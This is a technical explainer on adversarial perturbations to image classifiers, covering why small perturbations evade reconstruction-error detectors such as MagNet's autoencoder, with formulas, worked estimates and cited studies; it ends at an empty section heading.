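# Detecting adversarial examples when the perturbation is small

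## What is a small adversarial perturbation, and what does it mean to detect one?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. It usually looks the same as the original to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They added faint patterns to photographs until AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the day, labelled every picture in their published sample an ostrich. The average change to a pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or less than two grey levels out of 255.

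Building classifiers that answer correctly on such inputs was hard, so some researchers tried to detect the perturbed inputs instead, before the model acts on them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten of these detectors, all published within about a year. Many detectors catch large perturbations but miss small ones. One popular design measures how badly an autoencoder (a network trained to copy its input) reproduces an image, and it can do no better than guessing when the perturbation is small enough.

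Researchers use both "small" and "detect" in more than one sense, so readers often can't compare two published detection rates until they know which senses apply.

### Norms and units

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers. A 28 by 28 grey image from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 of them. A 32 by 32 colour image from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. With values running from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255. The perturbation, usually written δ, is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to the image, and its size depends on the norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use:

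- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 may move every value in the image by up to eight grey levels.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length: square every change, add them up, take the square root.
- L0 is the number of pixels altered, however large each alteration. A pixel counts once even if all three of its colours change.

They pass no judgement on which norm best matches human vision, and they use these three mainly because most earlier work does.

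The mean square of the perturbation also matters here, because autoencoder detectors usually work with mean squared differences. It is the L2 norm squared, divided by the number of values. For a 32 by 32 colour image in which every value changes by the same amount, the conversions are:

| Change in every value | L2 norm | Mean square |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.217 | 0.0000154 |
| 2/255 | 0.435 | 0.0000615 |
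| 4/255 | 0.869 | 0.000246 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.00098 |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 0.0039 |

The L2 norm is proportional to the size of the change and the mean square to the size squared, so going from eight grey levels to one divides the L2 norm by 8 and the mean square by 64. The L2 norm also depends on the size of the image, so it means little unless the image size is given. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by one grey level gives an L2 norm of 1.52, close to what eight grey levels give on a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image. The mean square for a change of one grey level is 0.0000154 at any image size.

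The perturbation budget, ε, needs the same care because some papers give it in whole grey levels and others use their network's internal scale. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known picture in the field, where ε is 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record on that network's scale. Robustness claims commonly assume an L-infinity budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255, about a tenth as much, for CIFAR-10. MNIST can tolerate the larger budget because nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank, and people can still read the digits easily.

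### How attackers find the perturbation

The attacks below all use the gradient of the model's loss. The loss, L(θ, x, y), is a number that is high when a model with parameters θ does badly on input x with correct label y. Its gradient with respect to x gives the direction in which a slight change to each pixel value raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of the full permitted size in that direction:

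x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Their explanation of why this works also shows why tiny changes do so much damage. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n values moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by ε times n times the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image and a change of one grey level, that is about twelve times the average weight size, the same as switching twelve values from black to white. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If the weights are all equally large, random signs typically shift the total by only about 0.22 of a weight, 55 times less. The perturbation does harm because its changes are coordinated, so a test that measures only how much noise an image contains has very little to detect.

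Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the stronger version standard. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point within the budget and takes many short steps of size α:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for the projection, which moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit after each step. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

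FGSM and PGD both take the perturbation budget as given. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. For a linear two-class model f(x) = w·x + b, the perturbation −f(x)w/‖w‖² moves the image straight to the decision boundary, the surface where the model switches from one answer to the other. Deep networks have curved boundaries, so DeepFool makes a linear approximation at the current point, steps to the estimated boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Multiplying the resulting perturbation by 1.02 moves the image just across the boundary. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's L2 norm, against 12% for FGSM at the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of images. On GoogLeNet, a much larger network for full-size photographs, the figures were 0.19% and 4.7%.

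The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the search into a single minimisation. In its L2 form the attacker picks a wrong class t and minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Z_t(x′), −κ )

Here Z is the vector of logits, the raw class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, and a binary search finds the weight c. When the confidence setting κ is 0, the second term reaches its minimum once the logit of class t equals the highest logit among the other classes. After that, only the size of the perturbation matters. With a larger κ, the logit of class t must lead by κ before the second term reaches its minimum, so a more confident error requires a larger perturbation.

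### Two meanings of "small"

A perturbation can be small because the attacker had a small budget, or because the attacker stopped as soon as the model's answer changed. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) calls the first kind of attack fixed-budget and the second minimum-norm. FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes them as using the entire budget to reduce the model's confidence in the right answer as much as possible. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 are minimum-norm attacks.

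On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 change of 0.33 to reach a wrong class picked at random, and 0.17 to reach whichever wrong class was easiest. The network was only 80% accurate, and images it already misclassified needed no change, so the easiest-class average is probably nearer 0.21 for the images it classified correctly. That is about one grey level per pixel value. PGD with ε = 8/255 can change an image by up to 1.74, about eight times as much. Even ε = 2/255, which most people in the field would call tiny, allows a change of up to 0.43, twice what the easiest error needs. PGD uses the extra distance to raise the model's confidence in the wrong class. Carlini and Wagner also found that the wrong class's logit rises almost linearly between the original image and the adversarial one, so distance beyond the boundary should translate fairly directly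 into confidence.

A minimum-norm example has no such surplus. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that with κ = 0, any slight further change may return the image to its correct class. A detector that blurs or compresses the image and checks whether the answer changes is therefore much more likely to catch an example this close to the boundary than a confident error produced with a budget of 2/255, although both count as small perturbations.

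The literature does not always distinguish the two. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nowhere to Hide*, rightly observe that an attacker can escape a detector by adjusting the perturbation level, either by lowering the control parameter or by switching to another attack. But they then treat "slight perturbations" as a single detection task. Lowering ε on PGD and switching to Carlini-Wagner produce different kinds of perturbation, and a detector's success on one is weak evidence that it will succeed on the other.

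The families differ more in where the attacker stops than in the algorithm. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) builds a minimum-norm attack by repeating a fixed-budget step while adjusting the budget. This helps with testing because one run gives the classifier's accuracy at every budget, which is the share of images whose smallest successful perturbation exceeds that budget.

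Attacks that aim for the "minimum" perturbation also don't always find it. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of published attacks and scored each by how close it came to the smallest perturbations any of them found, with 100% as the best possible score. On five CIFAR-10 models, four of them defended, the best L2 attacks scored 92.9%, while a widely used implementation of DeepFool scored 40.6%. A detector that catches DeepFool examples may therefore be catching perturbations well above the true minimum.

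Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a single gradient step changes the answer of a convolutional network, the usual type for images, with probability at least 0.95 when the weights are random. They also prove that for typical inputs the L2 length of the step is of the order of ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values. That quantity is the root-mean-square pixel value, which cannot exceed 1 however large the picture, so the change per value shrinks as pictures grow. If the root-mean-square value is 0.5 and the theorem's constant, which the paper leaves unspecified, is 1, the change is 2.3 grey levels per value for a 32 by 32 colour image and a third of a grey level for a 224 by 224 one.

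An 8-bit file cannot store a change of a third of a grey level, but changing one value in nine by a full level has the same L2 norm as changing every value by a third. The proof covers only untrained two-class networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions, so it does not tell us how small a perturbation can fool any classifier in use. Experiments show that very small perturbations can also fool trained networks. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, which classifies full-size photographs, give wrong answers by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

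### Scores, thresholds and what the attacker knows

A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate is meaningful only alongside the false positive rate. A detector that flags 40% of inputs at random has a rate of 40% for both, and any detector whose two rates are equal is performing at chance.

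Carlini and Wagner took two detectors that worked well on MNIST and tested them on CIFAR-10, where a 70% detection rate came with a 40% false positive rate. They counted this as a failure because, although clearly better than chance, it is useless in most settings. If one input in a thousand were adversarial, such a detector would raise about 570 false alarms for every adversarial example it caught.

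Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial example a higher score than a random clean input. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC can make a detector look more useful than it is, because few users would tolerate most of the thresholds it covers. Suppose clean and adversarial scores follow bell curves of equal width, with the adversarial curve shifted up by one standard deviation. The AUC is then 0.76, but at a false positive rate of 5% the detector catches only 26% of attacks. With a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, the AUC is 0.53 and the detector catches 6% of attacks at the same false positive rate.

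These rates also depend on what the attacker knew. In a detector-unaware attack, which Carlini and Wagner call zero-knowledge, the attacker optimises against the classifier alone. In a detector-aware attack, the attacker optimises against both the classifier and the detector. The strongest form, which they call perfect-knowledge, assumes access to the detector's parameters as well as its design. They also define a limited-knowledge attacker, who knows the detector's design and how it was trained but has no access to the trained detector, and so develops the attack on a copy. A detector that fails against the unaware attacker will fail against the others too. Passing that test is much weaker evidence, because the unaware attacker has no reason to avoid the features that the detector measures.

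### Flagging the input or preventing the error

Suppose an attacker perturbs an image, the classifier still labels it correctly, and the detector does not flag it. Whether the detector has failed depends on its purpose. If it is meant to flag every perturbed input, because the operator wants to know about any tampering, this is a miss. If it is meant to prevent wrong answers, this is a success, and so is flagging any input the classifier would have got wrong. A later section formally defines this second standard, called robust risk with detection.

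Flagging every perturbed input gets harder as ε falls, because clean and perturbed images become more alike. Any score that varies smoothly with the input takes nearly the same values on both, so the detection rate falls towards the false positive rate. Preventing wrong answers, however, gets easier, because every perturbation allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one. Reducing ε therefore cannot increase the number of images on which some allowed perturbation causes an error, and eventually the only errors left are those the classifier makes on clean data.

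*Evasion Attacks* (2026) shows the trend with figures from a compact convolutional network on MNIST under 20-step PGD. The network's accuracy on clean digits was 98.63%.

| Budget ε (L-infinity) | In grey levels | Accuracy under PGD | Wrong answers with no detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 97.58% | 2.42% |
| 0.05 | 13 | 93.90% | 6.10% |
| 0.10 | 26 | 75.14% | 24.86% |
| 0.15 | 38 | 32.47% | 67.53% |
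| 0.20 | 51 | 6.02% | 93.98% |
| 0.30 | 77 | 0.41% | 99.59% |

At ε = 0.02, a system whose detector never flags anything has a detection rate of zero but still classifies 97.58% of attacked MNIST digits correctly. At ε = 0.30, the same system fails badly. On CIFAR-10, an average change of around one grey level was enough to fool an undefended network, so the range in which a missed perturbation does no harm is far narrower for photographs than for MNIST digits. Carlini and Wagner warned in 2017 against judging detectors on MNIST alone.

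The detector's job also determines which inputs belong in the test. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) calculates an attack's success rate only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack, whereas Cinà and colleagues divide by the whole test set. For the MNIST network at ε = 0.02, the first method gives a success rate of about 1.1% and the second gives 2.4%, most of which is error that was there before the attack. If the aim is to prevent errors, it makes sense for a detection study to keep only the successful attacks, but at low ε this leaves a small and unusual group of images that were already close to a decision boundary. A study that keeps every perturbed image tests the detector on a different set, and its detection rate may differ for that reason alone.

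Every successful example from a minimum-norm attack is misclassified by construction, however small the perturbation, so a detector that misses the perturbation also misses an error. Under a fixed-budget attack, a smaller ε leads to fewer errors on average across a test set, but it doesn't protect an image that lies one grey level from the decision boundary.

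## Why does a small perturbation barely change an autoencoder's reconstruction error?

Autoencoders reconstruct even clean images imperfectly, and the error is larger for some images than for others. The reconstructions from a shallow autoencoder that Liu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 typically differed from the originals by about six grey levels per pixel value. A perturbation of one or two grey levels adds little to an error of that size, and even less if the autoencoder copies part of the perturbation into its output.

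### MagNet's reconstruction detector

A well-known detector of this kind belongs to MagNet, a defence that Meng and Chen (2017) proposed in a paper of the same name. Some earlier detectors learned from adversarial examples, and Meng and Chen objected that such a detector generalises poorly to attacks that did not supply the examples. Theirs needs only clean images:

1. Train an autoencoder A on clean images, so that its output A(x) is as close as possible to its input x.
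2. Run the autoencoder on a separate validation set of clean images and record the reconstruction error of each, E(x) = ‖x − A(x)‖.
3. Choose the false positive rate that the application can tolerate, and set the threshold as low as that rate allows on the validation images.
4. Reject any new image whose error exceeds the threshold.

For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen trained on 45,000 photographs, held back 5,000 for validation and allowed a false positive rate of 0.5%, so about 25 of the validation photographs exceed the detector's threshold. To trigger the detector, a perturbation has to raise an ordinary photograph's reconstruction error above that of about 99.5% of the validation photographs. For MNIST, they used two autoencoders and allowed each a false positive rate of 0.1%, or five of the 5,000 validation digits.

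Nearly every possible array of 3,072 pixel values looks like static, and photographs of dogs and trucks occupy a tiny part of the space of such arrays. Meng and Chen base the design on the assumption that clean images lie close to a surface of much lower dimension, called a manifold, and that adversarial examples usually lie off it. An autoencoder trained only on clean images should return something on or near the manifold, so the distance from x to A(x) estimates how far x is from it.

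Even if all of that is true, an image with a perturbation of L2 length 0.2 is at most 0.2 further from the surface than the original was. By comparison, a typical clean CIFAR-10 image is about 1.25 from its own reconstruction, based on the mean squared error of 0.00051 that Liu and colleagues reported. Meng and Chen acknowledged that their detector becomes less effective when the reconstruction error is small, and for CIFAR-10 they added a second kind of detector that compares the classifier's outputs before and after reconstruction.

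### How far the error moves

Write r(x) = x − A(x) for the residual, and J for its Jacobian, the matrix that gives the rate at which each value of the residual changes with each value of the input. For a small perturbation δ,

r(x + δ) ≈ r(x) + Jδ

and the squared error becomes

‖r(x + δ)‖² ≈ ‖r(x)‖² + 2 r(x)·Jδ + ‖Jδ‖²

Dividing by the number of pixel values turns each term into a mean. The formula is exact for a linear autoencoder. A nonlinear autoencoder adds other second-order terms, but each is multiplied by the residual, so they should matter little when the autoencoder reconstructs the input well.

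The middle term multiplies the existing residual by the change in it, value by value, and adds up the products. If the attacker chose δ without regard to the autoencoder, roughly half the products are positive and half negative, and over thousands of pixel values they nearly cancel. For example, if a CIFAR-10 image has a clean error of 0.00051 and a perturbation of one grey level ends up entirely in the residual, with random signs, the middle term is typically about 0.000003, positive or negative. The last term is a sum of squares, so nothing in it cancels, and it adds 0.0000154, or 3% of the clean error.

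The clean residual is a vector of length 1.25, and the perturbation is a vector of length 0.217 at nearly a right angle to it. By Pythagoras, their sum has length about 1.27.

Usually only part of the perturbation reaches the residual. Call that part the removed fraction, g, and define it as the length of Jδ divided by the length of δ. If the autoencoder copies 80% of every change in its input into its output, the remaining 20% shows up in the residual and g is 0.2. When every pixel value moves by ε and the perturbation is unrelated to the residual, the mean squared error rises by about

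g²ε²

Halving either the budget or the removed fraction therefore divides the rise by four.

When g is near 0, the autoencoder reproduces fine detail, including the attacker's perturbation, so the residual barely changes. When g is 1, it removes the whole perturbation and returns the same picture it would have returned for the clean image. Even in this case, which is what a designer would hope for, the error rises by only ε².

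MagNet's CIFAR-10 detector adds up absolute differences (the L1 norm) instead of squared ones, but a small perturbation still barely changes the total. Where the residual is six grey levels, a change of one makes it seven or five with about equal probability, so the average stays at six. Only pixel values whose residual is smaller than the perturbation raise the total on average. Both their number and their average contribution grow in proportion to ε, so the rise in the total again grows with ε².

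### Can MagNet's network simply copy its input?

Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, warned that an unrestricted autoencoder can learn the identity function, which returns every input unchanged and is useless. Designers usually prevent this by forcing the image through a narrow internal representation or by adding noise to the training inputs. Researchers who detect image defects call this failure the "identical shortcut", and *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists it as a fundamental challenge for reconstruction-based methods.

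MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder has no narrow part. It has three convolutional layers, each with 3 by 3 filters and three channels, and never reduces the resolution. (Meng and Chen's table gives the last layer one channel, presumably a misprint, since the images have three.) Each internal layer therefore holds 3,072 numbers, as many as the image. The network has only 252 parameters, but copying an image needs very few. Each filter needs one central weight to pass one colour to the next layer, and its other weights can be zero.

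The copy would not be perfect, because every layer ends in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. A sigmoid is almost straight in the middle, so the first two layers can pass values on nearly unchanged. The last layer has to produce the full range from black to white, but its sigmoid flattens at both ends. If the earlier layers behave linearly and all brightnesses are equally common, a single sigmoid can at best reproduce brightness with a typical error of about 0.03, or eight grey levels. That error depends on how bright a pixel is, and very little on whether anyone has tampered with it.

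There is good evidence that convolutional networks that can copy their input tend to learn to do so in training. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, trained networks without a bottleneck to reproduce a single picture of a handwritten 7. The networks could have learned to draw that 7 whatever the input, but convolutional networks of up to about five layers learned to copy their input fairly accurately, including clothing and abstract patterns they had never seen. Convolution favours copying because it computes each output from nearby inputs and applies the same rule everywhere in the picture, and copying is a rule of this kind. Fully connected networks, which lack this structure, did not reliably learn to copy even from 60,000 digits. Zhang and colleagues used 128 channels per layer and a different activation function from MagNet's, so their result makes near-copying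 plausible for MagNet but does not prove it.

Meng and Chen also trained the CIFAR-10 network as a denoising autoencoder, which had to recover clean photographs from copies with random noise of standard deviation 0.025, about six grey levels. This discourages copying, since returning the noisy input unchanged would give a mean squared error of 0.025², or 0.000625. The network lowers its error by blurring slightly wherever the lost detail adds less error than that. The fraction of a perturbation it removes therefore probably lies between the extremes and depends on the perturbation's pattern. Blurring removes much of a perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel but very little of one that varies slowly across the picture.

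### A worked example

We can use a simple model to estimate detection performance from these numbers. We assume that clean and adversarial errors are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and that the adversarial mean is higher by g²ε². We set the standard deviation to 0.000255, half the mean clean error of 0.00051 from Liu and colleagues. The AUC is then Φ(g²ε² / (0.000255 × √2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The detection rates below use MagNet's false positive rate of 0.5%.

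| Change in every value | AUC, g = 1 | Detection rate, g = 1 | AUC, g = 0.2 | Detection rate, g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.52 | 0.6% | 0.50 | 0.5% |
| 2/255 | 0.57 | 1.0% | 0.50 | 0.5% |
| 4/255 | 0.75 | 5% | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 8/255 | above 0.99 | 90% | 0.54 | 0.8% |
| 16/255 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.67 | 2.5% |
| 32/255 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.96 | 46% |

These values are calculated, and no one has measured them on a real detector. The shift grows with the square of the budget, so when g is 1, the detector goes from nearly useless at a budget of 2/255 to nearly perfect at 8/255. If the autoencoder removes only a fifth of the perturbation (g = 0.2), the same transition happens at budgets five times as large. The shift equals one standard deviation of the clean errors when g times ε is about four grey levels, which requires a budget of about 20 grey levels when g is 0.2.

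Liu and colleagues saw the same general pattern when they plotted reconstruction errors for two attacks. PGD with ε = 0.1, about 26 grey levels, produced perturbations with an average L2 norm of 3.8. The mean square of these perturbations is roughly nine times the mean clean error, and the adversarial errors were clearly separated from the clean ones. The Carlini-Wagner perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.16, which would add less than 2% to the clean error even with g = 1, and the adversarial errors were hard to tell apart from the clean ones.

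The standard deviation of half the mean is a guess, but the AUC at one grey level (g = 1) does not depend much on it. The AUC would rise from 0.52 to 0.58 if the standard deviation were only a tenth of the mean, and would be 0.51 if it were as large as the mean.

The bell curves are a more serious simplification. Reconstruction errors cannot be negative, and a few images often have very large ones. In an exercise from the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), an autoencoder reconstructs 600 galaxy images that it has not trained on. The median error is 0.0012 and the largest is about ten times that. A long tail like this raises the threshold. If the clean errors in the example followed a log-normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the detection rate at 8/255 with g = 1 would fall from 90% to about 34%.

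The model also keeps the clean error fixed while g changes, although in practice the clean error and g tend to fall together. An autoencoder that copies almost everything also has a very small error on clean images, so a small disturbance may stand out. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on high-quality photographs. It reconstructed clean images with an error of about 0.0000005, a thousandth of the figure in the example, and its reconstruction error separated noisy images from clean ones with an AUC of 1.000. With a clean error that small, a perturbation of two grey levels would give an AUC of about 0.96 even at a g of 0.1, if the clean errors had a spread of half their mean.

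That is an exception, at least for random noise. Yamaç and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations in this experiment, and the same autoencoder did badly on most of the other kinds of damage they tried. Its AUC was 0.57 for blur, 0.44 for rain and 0.30 for underwater scenes, and it averaged 0.504 over all 16 test settings. A detector needs g²ε² to be large compared with the spread of its clean errors. Neither a high removed fraction nor a low clean error is enough by itself.

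### Why clean images differ so much

A detector receives only one image, so it has to compare the image's reconstruction error with the errors of other images, which have different content. If the defender also had the untouched original, even a rise of 0.0000154 in the error would be easy to see.

Most of the difference in reconstruction error between pictures comes from how much detail they contain. An autoencoder that smooths its input loses far more from a picture of gravel than from one of clear sky. Edges also add error, because even a slight blur across a sharp boundary greatly changes the brightness of nearby pixels. An untouched picture of gravel can therefore have a much higher error than a perturbed picture of sky.

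Yamaç and colleagues measured this effect with a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a probability distribution over internal codes. They blurred photographs and found that the autoencoder reconstructed the blurred versions better than the originals. Its error fell from about 0.0017 on clean images to 0.0002 under the strongest blur. As a blur detector, it had an AUC of 0.13, much worse than guessing, because the blurred images scored as more normal than the clean ones.

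An image's content also affects the error, though less reliably than one might expect. Schneider, Antensteiner and colleagues (2022), in *Autoencoders*, trained three types of convolutional autoencoder on CIFAR-10 photographs of dogs and used the reconstruction error to pick out the other nine classes. The AUC ranged from 0.53 for birds to 0.77 for cars. The reconstructions were blurry and mostly reflected colour. Trucks, whose colours differ from those of dogs, were fairly easy to pick out, while frogs, cats and deer were hard. Ships scored only 0.54 to 0.57 despite the blue around them.

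When Schneider and colleagues trained the same three designs on the MNIST digit 1, they detected every other digit with an AUC of at least 0.966. MNIST digits are simple white strokes on black, so clean images of one digit have similar errors and a different shape is easy to detect. On CIFAR-10, replacing a dog with a ship changes almost every pixel value by far more than any small perturbation would, yet the reconstruction error barely changes. This is another reason to distrust detectors that have succeeded only on MNIST.

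### What the residual measures

The idea that reconstruction error measures distance from clean data has a more precise replacement, at least for denoising autoencoders. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out what the best possible denoising autoencoder does when the training noise has a small standard deviation σ. If p(x) is the probability density of the clean data, its output is

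A(x) = x + σ² ∇ log p(x) + terms much smaller than σ²

Here ∇ log p(x) is the gradient of the log density, which points in the direction where images become more probable fastest. The residual is therefore approximately −σ²∇ log p(x), so the reconstruction error depends on how steeply the log density changes at x, not directly on how high the density is.

Clean data lie along ridges of high density, where the density gradient and the reconstruction error are both close to zero. A short step off a ridge produces a gradient proportional to the length of the step, so the squared error is proportional to the length squared. The smallest perturbations therefore change the error least, even with an ideal denoising autoencoder, which makes no mistakes that could hide them.

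Alain and Bengio also derived the autoencoder's Jacobian, which shows which parts of a perturbation are removed. Along the surface, the log density hardly curves, so the autoencoder copies the change into its reconstruction. It has to do this to distinguish a clean image from its neighbours. In directions that lead off the surface, the density drops sharply, and the autoencoder shrinks the change. Any part of a perturbation that runs along the surface therefore barely changes the residual.

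A special case gives a formula for g. Take one direction leading off the surface, and suppose that clean images scatter along it in a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. From Alain and Bengio's expression for the best reconstruction it follows that, in that direction,

g = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

With MagNet's training noise of 0.025, g would be 0.8 where clean images scatter by 0.0125 (about three grey levels), 0.5 where they scatter by 0.025, and 0.2 where they scatter by 0.05. Adding more noise during training raises g everywhere, so the autoencoder removes more of the perturbation but also more of the natural scatter, which raises the clean error. In the direction considered here, clean images leave a mean squared residual of g²τ², and the perturbation adds g²ε². The ratio of the added error to the clean error is therefore ε²/τ², which depends on the size of the perturbation relative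 to the natural variation but not on g.

The theory also predicts low errors in places where there are no data. Between two regions of high probability density, the density reaches a minimum, where its gradient is also zero. Alain and Bengio demonstrated this with 10,000 points along a spiral in two dimensions. Their trained autoencoder moved nearby points towards the closest arm of the spiral, and the error was close to zero halfway between two arms, where the direction of movement reversed. Bengio, who had previously believed that the error should be small only near the data, concluded in 2013 that this was a reason not to use reconstruction error as a measure of improbability.

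The theorem assumes unlimited data, unlimited capacity and vanishingly small noise, but MagNet has only 252 parameters. Even in the spiral experiment, Alain and Bengio trained the network several times and showed the two results that looked best. The theorem is best read as a limit on what better training could achieve, because a real autoencoder adds errors of its own.

### Autoencoders that reconstruct anomalies well

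Researchers also use reconstruction error to look for manufacturing faults, diseased tissue and network intrusions. Like Meng and Chen, they assume that an autoencoder trained on normal data will reconstruct anything else badly. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) explains that this requires the error to rise as an input's probability under the training data falls. Ordinary training does not enforce this, because it lowers the error on normal data without constraining the error on other inputs.

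Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that an autoencoder can reconstruct a point with zero error even when the point is arbitrarily far from all the training data. They began with principal component analysis, which finds the flat subspace that best fits the data and reconstructs each point as the nearest point in that subspace. Any point already in the subspace has zero error, and the subspace extends forever, so it includes points far from the data. A fully trained linear autoencoder finds the same subspace and has the same flaw.

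Many deep networks become linear away from the data. The common ReLU activation function outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. Bouman and Heskes argue that beyond the edge of the training data, the set of units that output zero may stop changing, in which case the network acts as a linear map and extends its low-error region outwards. They saw this in small two-dimensional examples, where some areas well outside the data had lower errors than much of the data.

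They then trained a convolutional autoencoder on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7, with an internal representation of only two numbers. Such a narrow bottleneck rules out the identical shortcut. They searched the two-dimensional space of codes for places with low error and decoded one code into an image. The image had some features of the training digits but did not look like any of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. With an autoencoder trained on 0 and 1, the same procedure produced a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with 1.61 for the best-reconstructed real digit.

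Bouman and Heskes did not find such regions every time. The outcome depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some regions disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. They also built their anomalies by searching for them, so the experiments show that low-error anomalies exist but are weaker evidence of how often one would occur by chance.

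Yamaç and colleagues repeated the experiment with 4, 5 and 7 as the training digits and looked at ordinary digits from the other classes. The original design separated these from the training digits with an AUC of 0.866, and widening the bottleneck from two numbers to nine raised this to 0.893. The digit 8 had a large error, but the digit 1 had a small one. They suggest that this is because each normal class lies near its own surface, while the autoencoder learns a broader surface that includes all of them and the mixtures in between. A 1 is close to something the network can build from parts of 4, 5 and 7. As the range of images a network can reproduce grows, the distance from any given anomaly to the nearest of those images shrinks.

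A smaller network or a shorter training run narrows the range of images an autoencoder reconstructs well, but it can also worsen the reconstruction of normal images. Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on images of the digit 0 with 5% of 2s mixed in. After more than 4,000 passes through the data, it reconstructed both digits equally well. Stopping after 100 or 1,000 passes kept the 2s distinct, but the network had not yet learned to reconstruct the 0s accurately. Poor reconstructions of normal images raise the detection threshold, so the detector still misses anomalies. Contaminated training data are a separate problem from adversarial perturbations, but MagNet's designers faced the same choice between a network that reproduces too much and one that reconstructs clean images badly.

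Most of these results concern inputs far from the training data, whereas a small perturbation barely changes the error because the perturbed input is so close to that data. Even if an autoencoder passed every test for distant anomalies, a perturbation unrelated to its residual would still raise its error by only g²ε². The two failures share a cause, which is that training controls very little about the error beyond its size on clean images.

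### When the perturbation lines up with the residual

The calculation so far has assumed that the middle term, 2 r(x)·Jδ, cancels out, which happens only if the perturbation has no consistent relation to the residual. Suppose g is 1 and the perturbation points exactly along the residual, with an L2 length of 0.217, the same as a change of one grey level in every value. The middle term is then 0.00018, about 55 times its typical size for random signs and more than eleven times the squared term.

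Whether the error rises or falls depends on the perturbation's direction. A perturbation that points the same way as the residual raises the error from 0.00051 to 0.00070, and the AUC in the worked example rises from 0.52 to 0.70. One that points the opposite way lowers the error to 0.00035 and the AUC to 0.33, so adversarial images tend to have lower reconstruction error than clean ones. Since the residual is the image minus its reconstruction, moving against it moves the image towards the autoencoder's output. For an autoencoder that blurs, this amounts to blurring the image slightly in advance.

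An attack on the classifier alone isn't designed to move the image in either direction, but it could do so by chance. The residual of a blurring autoencoder consists largely of edges and texture, and an attacker may well strengthen or weaken the same edges to change the classifier's answer. For a perturbation of one grey level, a correlation of only 0.09 between the residual and the perturbation makes the middle term as large as the squared term. The combined effect would still be slight. If the correlation were positive on every image, the AUC would be about 0.53, and a mix of positive and negative correlations across images would partly cancel out.

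An attacker who knows the autoencoder can compute the residual and use it to choose the perturbation's direction. The term in the error change that depends on the perturbation's direction relative to the residual is proportional to the perturbation size ε, while the squared term is proportional to ε², so direction matters more relative to size as ε shrinks.

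## How do conventional detectors perform as the perturbation shrinks?

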